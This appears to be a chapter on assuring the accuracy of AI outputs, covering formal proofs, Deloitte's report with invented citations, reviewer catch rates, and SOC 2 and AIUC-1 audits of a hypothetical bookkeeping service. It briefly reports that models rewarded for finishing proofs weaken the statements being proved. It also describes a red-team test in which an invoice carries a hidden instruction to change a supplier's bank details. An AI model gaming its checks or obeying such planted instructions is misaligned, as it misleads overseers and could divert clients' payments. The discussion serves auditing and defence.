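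Retries also slow a service, and the delay falls on the tasks that need them. Redraws raised Gemma's average time per task from 7.0 to 9.5 seconds, but added about 7.8 seconds to each task that needed one. That delay hardly matters for a batch of invoices due at the end of the month.

It matters much more for a service that promises clients an answer within five seconds. If each attempt, including the check, takes two seconds, there is time for only two. At the error rates above, the checker would reject both attempts for about 30% of questions as hard as the poor scans, compared with fewer than 2 in 1,000 of the others. The service could reply within five seconds that a clerk will answer later, but the contract should specify whether that reply counts as an answer.

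### Machine-checked proofs

If a checker never approves a wrong output, $m$ is zero and no released output is wrong, however many errors the model makes. Proof checkers such as Lean and Rocq come very close to this, because they accept a formal proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. A valid proof found after 1,000 failed attempts is as good as one found on the first, so retries take time but add no errors, as long as nobody changes the statement that the model has to prove.

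Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a large application of this method. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes.

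The statements came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. By the zero-failure rule, a billion random inputs without a crash would support an upper limit of about three crashes in a billion, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random, and a proof covers the attacker's inputs too. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says the proofs total about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

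The proof checker checks all 180 million lines, so nobody has to read them to trust the result. People still have to read the statement being proved, because a proof that a program never crashes doesn't show that its results are right. For example, a library for reading images could return a blank picture every time without crashing.

The proofs also depend on a formal model of the computer. Anthropic's proofs cover code for RISC-V chips, but many servers use the x86 design, which is harder to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof that covers an entire x86 program running on Linux. Like Anthropic's proofs, it applies to the compiled code, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate it.

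A proof about source code is riskier if a language model has first rewritten the code in a formal language. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which models' formal descriptions of real systems scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the actual code. They also warn that rewarding a model for finishing a proof encourages it to weaken the statement being proved instead of finding the bug. The fuzz tests reduce the risk of a weakened statement because they existed before Claude began the proofs. The bookkeeping service could have one person approve the statement before the model starts, and block the model from editing it.

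Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean very different things by "formally verified" and that verified systems can still have bugs. A client who hears the phrase should ask to see exactly what was proved.

No proof can establish that the model read a smudged digit correctly, because the correct reading depends on what the supplier printed. But the service could have a model write the posting program and prove that the program never posts two invoices with the same supplier and invoice number. The proof would hold for every possible batch, but the client could still pay the same bill twice if the supplier sent invoice 1042 again as 1042-A.

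## Deloitte's report to the Australian government: invented references and human review

When no program can check a model's output, companies usually have a person review it. In 2025, the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a report that cited nonexistent books and articles and included an invented court quotation. Staff had used generative models to prepare the citations, and their review caught only some of the errors.

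### What happened

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that penalize job seekers who fail to meet the conditions of their welfare payments. CFO Dive reported that the contract was originally worth about A$440,000. Deloitte dated its final report July 4, 2025.

Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, found the errors. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, recounts that Rudge noticed a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. Rudge had never heard of the book, and its title was outside Crawford's field. On August 22, a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of doubtful sources. According to emails the department later released,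 Crawford had confirmed that two works cited under her name did not exist. One of them appeared in six footnotes, each with specific page numbers.

Five days later, the journalist wrote again about a court case on automated welfare debts. Deloitte had attributed two quoted sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's order, but the order contains neither those paragraphs nor the sentences.

Deloitte explained the cause in a letter of September 2, which the Department of Finance released. Just before delivery, staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI tool, to shorten a summary of the court case and to "complete and format citations". For the citations, they gave the tools the drafts and a full source list. A model asked to complete a citation may still invent a plausible title or page number to fill a gap. Deloitte had trained its staff to check outputs against source materials.

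The department published a corrected version on October 3. *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of the Australian Financial Review's coverage, describes a new disclosure that Deloitte had used tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The disclosure covers the analysis of computer code, a separate use of AI that the department had approved. Deloitte's covering letter does not mention any disclosure of the tools used to prepare the citations.

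Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary of the department, complained on September 8 that Deloitte had never told the department that AI caused the errors. Rishniw also asked for the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract's value, and Deloitte repaid it. In its October 14 apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". By December, the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

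Deloitte first told the department that the errors affected only the footnotes and reference list, but later acknowledged errors in its summary of the court case too. It maintained throughout that its findings were sound. This is plausible for findings about the software, which the firm could base on code and interviews, but less plausible for recommendations that relied on published research. After the errors were discovered, Deloitte's chief risk officer directed what the firm called a comprehensive independent review of the original documents, and the firm then corrected them. But the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections on February 3, 2026.

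### Validity, vouching and tracing

In accounting, an entry is valid if it records something that happened. A fictitious entry, such as a sale to a customer who does not exist, can have a believable name, date and amount. An invented reference is the equivalent in a research report. The false Crawford reference named a real author and a real publisher, and its title was similar to that of a book Crawford had written.

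*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of references from several models, cites earlier work in which invented references often paired real authors with fictitious titles, which makes them hard to spot by eye. Deloitte faced similar allegations in Canada. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes fake studies with real researchers' names in a health care report.

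Auditors vouch an entry in the output by looking for the source behind it, and trace a source by looking for it in the output. In the invoice batch, the three-way match vouches each posting against an order and a receipt, while the sequence check traces each file received to the ledger.

Suppose the bookkeeping service's model writes a client this passage about a freight company: "The carrier raised its rates by 9% in June (letter of June 3). It blamed the price of fuel (letter of June 3). You can cancel on 30 days' notice (contract, clause 14)." The client's file contains the letter, the contract and an email of June 10. Vouching gives these results:

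| Statement | What the source contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rates rose by 9% in June | The letter announces a 9% rise in June | Supported |
| The carrier blamed fuel | The letter blames a shortage of drivers | Real source, wrong statement |
| The client can cancel on 30 days' notice | The contract has only 12 clauses | Invented source |

The clerk then traces the file's contents to the passage. The letter also announces a second increase in August, and the email offers a discount for early payment. The passage mentions neither, although both affect what the client will pay.

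Vouching finds inventions because the clerk can pick an invented item from the output and look for its source. It cannot find the missing discount, because the output has no sentence about it to pick. Tracing finds the discount but misses clause 14, which is not in the file. Removing low-confidence claims, as a conformal filter does, can reduce inventions but may also create omissions, which makes tracing more important.

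Tracing requires a complete list of sources and a rule about what the output must include, and an invoice batch has both. There is no complete list of what should be read for a report on welfare law, but a reviewer could still trace the main points of each interview to the findings.

### Real sources that do not support the statement

Deloitte cited the court case under a number that belongs to an unrelated migration case. A program that checked only whether the number existed would have accepted the citation. The reviewer has to check that the source exists, that its details are right and that it supports the statement citing it.

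People can disagree about whether a source supports a claim. Deloitte recommended building the software from separate modules and cited an article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney, under the wrong title, as support. The journalist objected that Carney argues against overly restrictive conditions on welfare. Deloitte replied that a modular system would allow more human judgment, and called the apparent conflict "largely academic". A specification for a report should therefore define what counts as support, for example by requiring that the source contain a passage that states the same point.

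A writer can replace an invented reference with a real one without showing that the new source supports the text, as Deloitte did in its corrections. Deloitte proposed to replace the invented Crawford book in all six footnotes with the same real chapter, which Crawford had co-written, and gave no page numbers. It also replaced an invented article on social security with a real article by the same author about the office of Australia's information commissioner. These sources may support the statements attached to them, but Deloitte offered them after writing those statements, so a reader has to compare each source with the text to find out.

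Officials also checked the references in a worksheet that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released. They marked about a third of the roughly 140 entries for the final report as needing review. Many of these had small faults, such as a wrong year or a missing co-author. The worksheet has columns for the finding, notes and a link, but none for the statement each source was meant to support. "Accurate" therefore seems to mean that the source exists and its details match the reference.

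### How many errors reviewers catch

The worksheet is also evidence that careful reviewers can be inconsistent. The officials knew that the documents contained errors and were looking for them. Deloitte had cited a 2017 Commonwealth Ombudsman report five times as number 3 instead of number 2, and the officials caught the error three times and missed it twice. They also accepted a reference to a 2025 law in one document but could not find the law's details when checking the other.

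Biro and colleagues measured this more systematically in 2025. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians corrected the errors before "sending" the replies.

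According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to adequately address the errors, and 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts were sent unedited. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. If the 13 to 15 refers to each error separately, physicians caught only 25% to 35% of the errors. At a catch rate of 30%, review would reduce the error rate from 5% to 3.5%.

The study was small and simulated, and human review has worked much better elsewhere. *For the record* (2026), a review of AI note-taking in health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. One possible reason is that a clinician who was present at a conversation remembers what the patient said, while someone checking a drafted reply has to look up the facts. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because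 a reviewer has to notice what is missing.

Invented references pass expert review too. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all papers from three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference. More than 100 of those papers were in the main or Findings proceedings of EMNLP 2025. In biomedicine, *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a study of checking tools, cites a rise in affected papers from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Peer review evidently does not guarantee that a reference exists, though the share of invented references that reviewers catch is unknown because nobody knows how many they removed.

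### What a signed review proves

A signature shows that a person approved an output, but not that they opened the sources or would have noticed an error. This matters to auditors, who often rely on review controls. A review is better evidence if the reviewer records the passage that supports each statement, because a second person can then check the work.

The department's checks before publication show how easily a reviewer can look at references without tracing them to their sources. On July 1, an official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" that included broken links in 11 footnotes. Three led to missing pages, while others contained only a stray space. The invented Crawford book had no link in the final report, so testing links would not have exposed it.

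The service can plant errors to measure how much a reviewer catches. Suppose it adds 20 known errors to a batch and a clerk finds 14 of them, along with 35 real errors. A catch rate of 70% implies that the batch had about 50 real errors, of which 15 remain. With only 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 46% to 88%, so the number remaining could plausibly be from 5 to 42. The service must keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before release.

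The estimate is valid only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems that review scientific papers, tested this kind of measurement with 357 planted errors. Most systems caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. Three of the better systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, and two others caught less than 3% of all errors. Similarly, a clerk who finds every misplaced decimal point may overlook an invented book attributed to a real author.

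A second review of a random sample measures the first reviewer's catch rate on real errors. The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdicts. Suppose the first finds 30 errors in the sample, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The first reviewer caught 18 of the second's 24, or 75%, which suggests that the sample had 40 errors. Together they found 36, so about 4 remain. If both tend to overlook the same kind of error, the true number remaining is higher.

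Reviewers also need enough time. Vouching 140 references at ten minutes each would take one person about 23 hours. The department's timetable for the final report allowed one day for its own comments and one day for Deloitte's edits and formatting. Deloitte could have checked the sources earlier, but it had little time to do so after the last draft. In the invoice batch, each comparison takes two minutes, so a clerk who approves 60 postings an hour cannot have compared them all. The service should limit each clerk to about 30 an hour and investigate faster approvals.

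Programs can do some of the reviewer's work. In October 2026, Western Australia sought a refund from Deloitte for an A$166,000 report on merging universities. The report contained invented references, even though Deloitte had disclosed its use of AI. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* that two costs in the report's appendix added up to A$659 million, but the report gave their total as A$399 million. A spreadsheet formula would have caught that error, leaving the reviewer more time to read the sources.

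## SOC 2 and AIUC-1: what an auditor can sign

A client who does not want to rely on the bookkeeping service's own reviewers can ask for a report from an independent accountant. Many accounting firms already offer services for AI systems, including impact and risk assessments, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* lists SOC, FedRAMP (the US government's cloud-security program) and HITRUST (a security framework common in health care) among the existing frameworks against which KPMG offers formal assurance over AI systems. A good report against a security framework is evidence that the service protects the client's invoices, but not that the model reads them correctly.

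### The combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance

In October 2026, the AICPA announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that writes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and sells insurance for them. The offering combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The Journal of Accountancy reports that the offering is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027.

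One independent accountant carries out a SOC 2 examination, while AIUC-1 divides the work among several parties. Outside auditors accredited by AIUC assess the controls around one identified agent system. AIUC runs technical tests on the system, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. AIUC explained this division of work in July 2026 in its response to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators worldwide.

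The outside auditors do not have to be accountants. BSI, the UK's national standards body, advertises the controls audit in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Sensiba, an American accounting firm, has provisional accreditation.

AIUC-1 covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. The tests closest to accuracy are in the reliability part, which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes as testing against hallucinations and unauthorized tool calls. The right-hand column below applies three AIUC-1 requirements to the invoice batch.

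| Requirement | What it involves | In the invoice batch |
|---|---|---|
| D002 | Outside experts test for hallucinations at least every three months | Testers look for suppliers or amounts that appear on no document |
| D003 | Limits on which tools the agent may use, with records of each use and, optionally, human approval | The agent may pay only approved suppliers, up to a set amount |
| D004 | Testers try to make the agent take unauthorized actions, read restricted data or make decisions outside its scope | A test invoice contains a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank details |

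D002 is mandatory for agents that generate text or speech. The text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* requires a report with the risks tested, the methods, the findings and the progress of any fixes, but sets no maximum error rate. Unless AIUC applies its own pass mark, a service whose model invented a supplier on 3% of the test invoices could apparently meet D002 by documenting the result and its remedy. AIUC recommended to the Financial Stability Board that a report on an AI system record the acceptance criteria for its tests, so a client should ask what criteria were used.

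The results also depend on how the testers choose their cases. D004 uses attempts designed to make the agent misbehave, so their success rate doesn't measure how often the agent makes errors in ordinary work. For example, an agent could refuse every unauthorized payment and still post "1.250" as $1.25 when the period is a thousands separator and the amount is $1,250.

A quarterly test can easily miss a temporary fault. If each test takes one day, Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, which lasted 31 days, would have had about a one in three chance of coinciding with a test. The bug that kept deleting Claude Code's old reasoning lasted 15 days and would have had about a one in six chance. Even a test during the routing fault might not have revealed it, because at first it affected only 0.8% of requests.

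Reassessing a system after each important change would close part of this gap. AIUC recommended to the Financial Stability Board that financial institutions reassess an AI system when its model version, prompts, data sources, tools, permissions or intended use changes materially. The bookkeeping service could do this for its own changes, but for changes to a hosted model it would also need a contract requiring the vendor to announce them.

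The standard also changes. In *AIUC-1 Certification*, Fin, which sells customer-service agents, quotes AIUC's description of the standard as "refreshed quarterly". Certificates issued in different quarters may therefore rest on different requirements, so a client should check which version applied.

### What an AIUC-1 certificate is worth

AIUC distinguishes certification, which usually shows that a system meets specified criteria, from assurance, which evaluates whether the controls suit a particular use and work there. It says neither guarantees safety. It also warned the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a customer has configured the system properly. The bookkeeping service therefore can't rely on its model vendor's certificate alone.

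KPMG obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's professionals by voice and summarizes their expertise for use in client work and elsewhere. CFO Dive reported that KPMG was the first Big Four accounting firm to obtain one. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli called the certificate evidence of rigor but said it "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks". The certificate covers security, reliability and governance controls, so a KPMG client cannot learn from it how often the agent misreports what an expert told it, even if one of the tests behind the certificate measured something similar.

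The independence of the process is also open to doubt. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, whose inflated ratings of the companies that paid them contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insured agents that failed.

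Their reply is somewhat convincing for large losses, such as a fraudulent payment, if AIUC has insured the agent. It is less convincing for small errors that would rarely lead to an insurance claim. If 2% of the invoices in a batch have the wrong expense account, the client's books are unreliable, but AIUC probably pays nothing.

Zeltser also notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a company decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. The company also chooses its own auditor. Zeltser advises buyers to check which model versions, tools and data flows the audit covered and to ask for the results of the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

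### Agreed-upon procedures on accuracy

An accountant can also report on a model's accuracy without giving an opinion. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* offers agreed-upon procedures for AI systems under AT-C section 215, the AICPA's standard for them. The possible steps include recalculating accuracy figures on a sample, inspecting validation documents, evaluating bias tests and examining how the company detects drift. The firm argues that SOC reports were not designed to validate a model's accuracy.

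The value of a recalculation as evidence depends on the records the accountant starts from. Suppose the bookkeeping service reports that its model read 2,480 of 2,500 test invoices correctly. If the accountant just counts the service's own marks, they will confirm the 99.2% even if the service marked wrong readings as right or left out poor scans. The accountant would get new evidence about the model by drawing 300 postings from the ledger and comparing each one with its invoice.

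The client then has to interpret the result. If 2 of the 300 postings are wrong, the sample does not show that the batch meets the contract's 1% limit, because the 95% upper confidence limit for the batch's error rate is about 2.1%. Many clients would still read "two exceptions in 300" as a pass, because the error rate in the sample is only 0.67%.

The parties can avoid this misreading by including a sampling plan in the procedures. They might agree that the accountant will check 913 randomly selected postings and report whether more than four are wrong. The accountant still gives no opinion, but the client knows in advance what each result will mean. At two minutes per posting, the checks would take about 30 hours.

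### The AICPA's drafts and practice aid

The AICPA published a draft revision of the Trust Services Criteria on October 28, 2026, according to a news release reproduced by Targeted News Service. The draft would combine overlapping criteria, remove some that are no longer needed and add requirements in areas that need more attention. According to Umesh, it adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), disclosure of AI-generated outputs, training data management and the risks of automated decisions.

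None of these topics directly concerns the accuracy of outputs. Model monitoring comes closest, since a service that monitors its model may measure the model's errors. Umesh describes no change specific to processing integrity. The additions are points of focus, which are optional, so a service could satisfy the revised criteria without stating an error rate.

The AICPA is accepting comments until January 15, 2027. If it approves the revision, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, and organizations may adopt them earlier.

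Accounting firms already apply the existing criteria to AI. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* extends the processing integrity category to AI systems. For systems that support decisions, it suggests procedures for corrupted inputs and model drift, such as limiting access to the model's code, logging its behavior and recording every version. These controls would help a service find out why it misread invoices, but would not measure how many it misread.

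In November 2026, the AICPA proposed updates to a second set of rules, the description criteria, which govern how management describes its system in a SOC 2 report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). In that description, the bookkeeping service could name the model and version, state the 1% limit, define a wrong posting and disclose how many invoices go to clerks.

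The AICPA's practice aid of October 2026 is for auditors of financial statements, so it applies to the client's own auditor. Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, reports that one part covers companies' use of AI in financial reporting and the other auditors' use of it. Auditors should determine early how far a company relies on AI, and consider risks such as hallucinations, poor data and results that nobody can explain.

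The practice aid also distinguishes AI from standard automation, because the difference may affect how the auditor assesses risk. The AICPA plans to add more detailed guidance on evaluating audit evidence when a company uses AI. Over the past year, it has issued guidance on how AI may affect SOC 2 and SOC 1 engagements. SOC 1 reports cover controls relevant to customers' financial reporting, so the client's auditor may want one from the bookkeeping service.

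### SOC 2 reports by model providers

OpenAI's SOC 2 type 2 report for January to June 2025 covered security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, according to the website stateofai.pages.dev. That list omits only processing integrity from the five SOC 2 categories. Every major AI vendor now has a type 2 report, according to the same site, but the reports vary in scope.

A model provider has a good reason to leave processing integrity out of its SOC 2 report. It doesn't know what a correct answer would be for every customer, so it cannot promise a general error rate. But it could make narrower commitments, for example that every request goes to the model the customer named, with the settings the customer chose, and that the bill shows the right number of tokens. An auditor could test the first commitment by comparing request logs with server configurations. Anthropic's routing fault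 would have breached a commitment to send requests only to servers set up for them, even when the model's answer was right.

### The argument that only controls can be assured

*Can We Truly Audit AI?*, by the American accounting and consulting firm LBMC, argues that outside auditors "cannot provide reasonable assurance on a Generative AI's output". The firm reasons that because the output can vary, an auditor can never be confident that it is complete, accurate and free of misstatement. In its view, auditors can still examine the controls, for example by checking that nobody can tamper with the prompt or that people reviewed the output as the company's rules required.

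Two other reasons support this position better than variation does. First, auditors need criteria that competent people apply consistently, and no such criteria exist for judging whether a market analysis is sound or a contract summary is fair. Second, a vendor may replace the model during the audit period, and the new model may misread invoices in July even if the auditor found no errors in June.

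Variation in a model's outputs is by itself a weak objection to auditing them. Bookkeepers are inconsistent too, and auditors have long given opinions on their work. The postings for a finished month are also fixed, so the auditor can check them without rerunning the model.

LBMC defines reasonable assurance as the confidence an auditor can obtain in the completeness and accuracy of a statement. An auditor can test the statement "No more than 1% of June's postings are wrong" without having to show that every posting is right.

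Auditors of financial statements face the same issue. If a model posts most of a company's purchases, the auditor's opinion on the accounts depends partly on whether those postings are correct. If no evidence could give reasonable assurance about them, auditors would have to qualify their opinion on any company for which such postings were material. The AICPA's practice aid instead helps auditors assess the risks and plan their response.

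### Opinions based on samples

Auditors often check only part of a ledger and project the errors they find to the rest. Many use monetary-unit sampling, which makes larger amounts more likely to be selected. Suppose the 10,000 postings total $8 million and the auditor can tolerate $80,000 of misstatement. The auditor counts through the ledger dollar by dollar and, at every 26,667th dollar, checks the posting that contains it, making 300 selections. This selects every posting above $26,667 and about one in 27 of the $1,000 postings.

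This method works well when the main risk is that recorded amounts are too high, but it is unlikely to find the European supplier's invoice, because the $1.25 posting has only about a 1 in 21,000 chance of being selected. If the model had posted the correct $1,250, the chance would have been about 1 in 21. To find amounts that are too low, the auditor should select from an independent record, such as the purchase orders, or give every posting the same chance of being selected.

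An opinion on the accounts also doesn't cover whether the service met the client's contract. If 101 postings are each wrong by $5, the accounts are off by at most $505, which hardly matters in a total of $8 million, but the service has exceeded its limit of 100 wrong postings. An auditor who wants to report on the contract has to count the wrong postings as well as measure the dollar error.

### Opinions on accounting estimates

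Some amounts in a company's accounts have no correct value when the auditor signs. For example, the company has to estimate how many customers will fail to pay or how much its warranties will cost. Auditors judge whether the estimate is reasonable. They may test the company's method, data and assumptions, make their own estimate, or look at what happened afterwards.

Suppose the client has not received June's electricity bill, and the bookkeeping service asks its model to estimate the cost. Three runs give $9,400, $9,800 and $10,100. The auditor calculates a reasonable range of $9,000 to $10,500 from earlier bills and meter readings. All three estimates are acceptable, even though they differ. If the service had posted $12,000, the auditor would treat the $1,500 difference from the nearest reasonable figure, $10,500, as a misstatement, as the PCAOB's standards require.

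The comparison with estimates has limits, because the company's method is hard to test when it is a language model. The model's written reasoning may not describe the process that produced its answer. AIUC warned the Financial Stability Board that such reasoning can give false assurance, and recommended relying instead on records of inputs, retrieved documents, tool calls and human approvals. For a model's estimate, the auditor has to rely more on an independent calculation or on later evidence, such as the actual bill.

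The range also leaves room for manipulation. If the service runs 40 similar estimates three times each and always posts the lowest answer, every posting could be within its range. With differences like those in the electricity example, the total would be about $14,700 lower than if the service had posted the average of each estimate's runs. Auditors are supposed to look for this bias across a company's estimates, but they will not see it if the service keeps only the run it posted, so the log should include every run.

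A range also works only for numeric outputs. An auditor can say that an electricity estimate should be between $9,000 and $10,500, but can't set such a range for a summary of a lease.

### Which objections survive

The lack of agreed criteria is the strongest argument against assurance on outputs. Suppose two accountants judge whether each of 300 monthly commentaries is "fair" and disagree about 30 of them. Neither could then support a claim that at most 1% are unfair, because the result would depend mainly on who did the checking. The service can instead ask for an opinion on a narrower claim, such as that every amount in the commentaries matches the ledger. An auditor could examine that claim, but a client might wrongly assume that the opinion also covers the advice.

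An auditor can give an opinion on a finished batch even if the model changed partway through, provided the sample is drawn at random from the whole batch, but the opinion could mislead. Suppose one version of the model posted 9,000 invoices with an error rate of 0.5%, and its replacement posted the last 1,000 with an error rate of 5%. The batch contains 95 wrong postings and meets the 1% limit, although the version now in use has ten times the error rate of the old one. The auditor should report the results for each version and check enough of the newer version's postings to support a separate figure.

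An auditor cannot guarantee how either a model or a control will perform in the future. A SOC 2 Type 2 opinion covers a past period, and a control that worked in June can fail in July. If uncertainty about the future ruled out assurance on outputs, it would rule out SOC 2 reports too.

Accountants even examine financial forecasts, giving an opinion on whether the assumptions provide a reasonable basis for the forecast and warning that actual results will usually differ. An accountant could examine a forecast of July's error rate similarly. The assumptions might be that the service will keep the same model version and prompt, and that the mix of suppliers will stay about the same. Controls over changes would be important evidence for the first assumption. LBMC is therefore right that controls matter, but they are most useful alongside a measured error rate.

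The table compares the reports that the bookkeeping service could commission for June's invoices. The last report would be an examination under the same family of AICPA standards as SOC 2, but it would test a claim about the outputs.

| Engagement | Main evidence | What the report could state |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 type 2 with processing integrity | Tests of controls over a period | The controls provided reasonable assurance that the service met its commitments |
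| AIUC-1 | An audit of controls and AIUC's technical tests | The agent system conforms to the standard |
| Agreed-upon procedures | The steps that the parties chose | 2 of 300 postings differed from their invoices |
| Examination of the error rate | A random sample of postings, compared with the invoices | Management's claim that at most 1% of June's postings are wrong is fairly stated |

### Assurance levels and access

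An auditor's conclusion also depends on how much the auditor could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits of leading AI developers' safety and security claims. The lowest level involves a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest involves continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

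These levels put more weight on access and resistance to deception than the accountants' distinction between limited and reasonable assurance does. High levels may be hard to reach because AI developers rarely let outsiders check their proprietary software, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*.

Access also matters for the invoice batch, because if the service supplies both the postings and the scans, a dishonest employee could replace a scan to match a wrong posting. An auditor could guard against this by asking a random selection of suppliers for copies of their invoices. Finding no errors in 299 postings would support the same 1% limit whether the auditor checked them against the scans or the suppliers' copies, but altered scans could hide errors from an auditor who relied on them.
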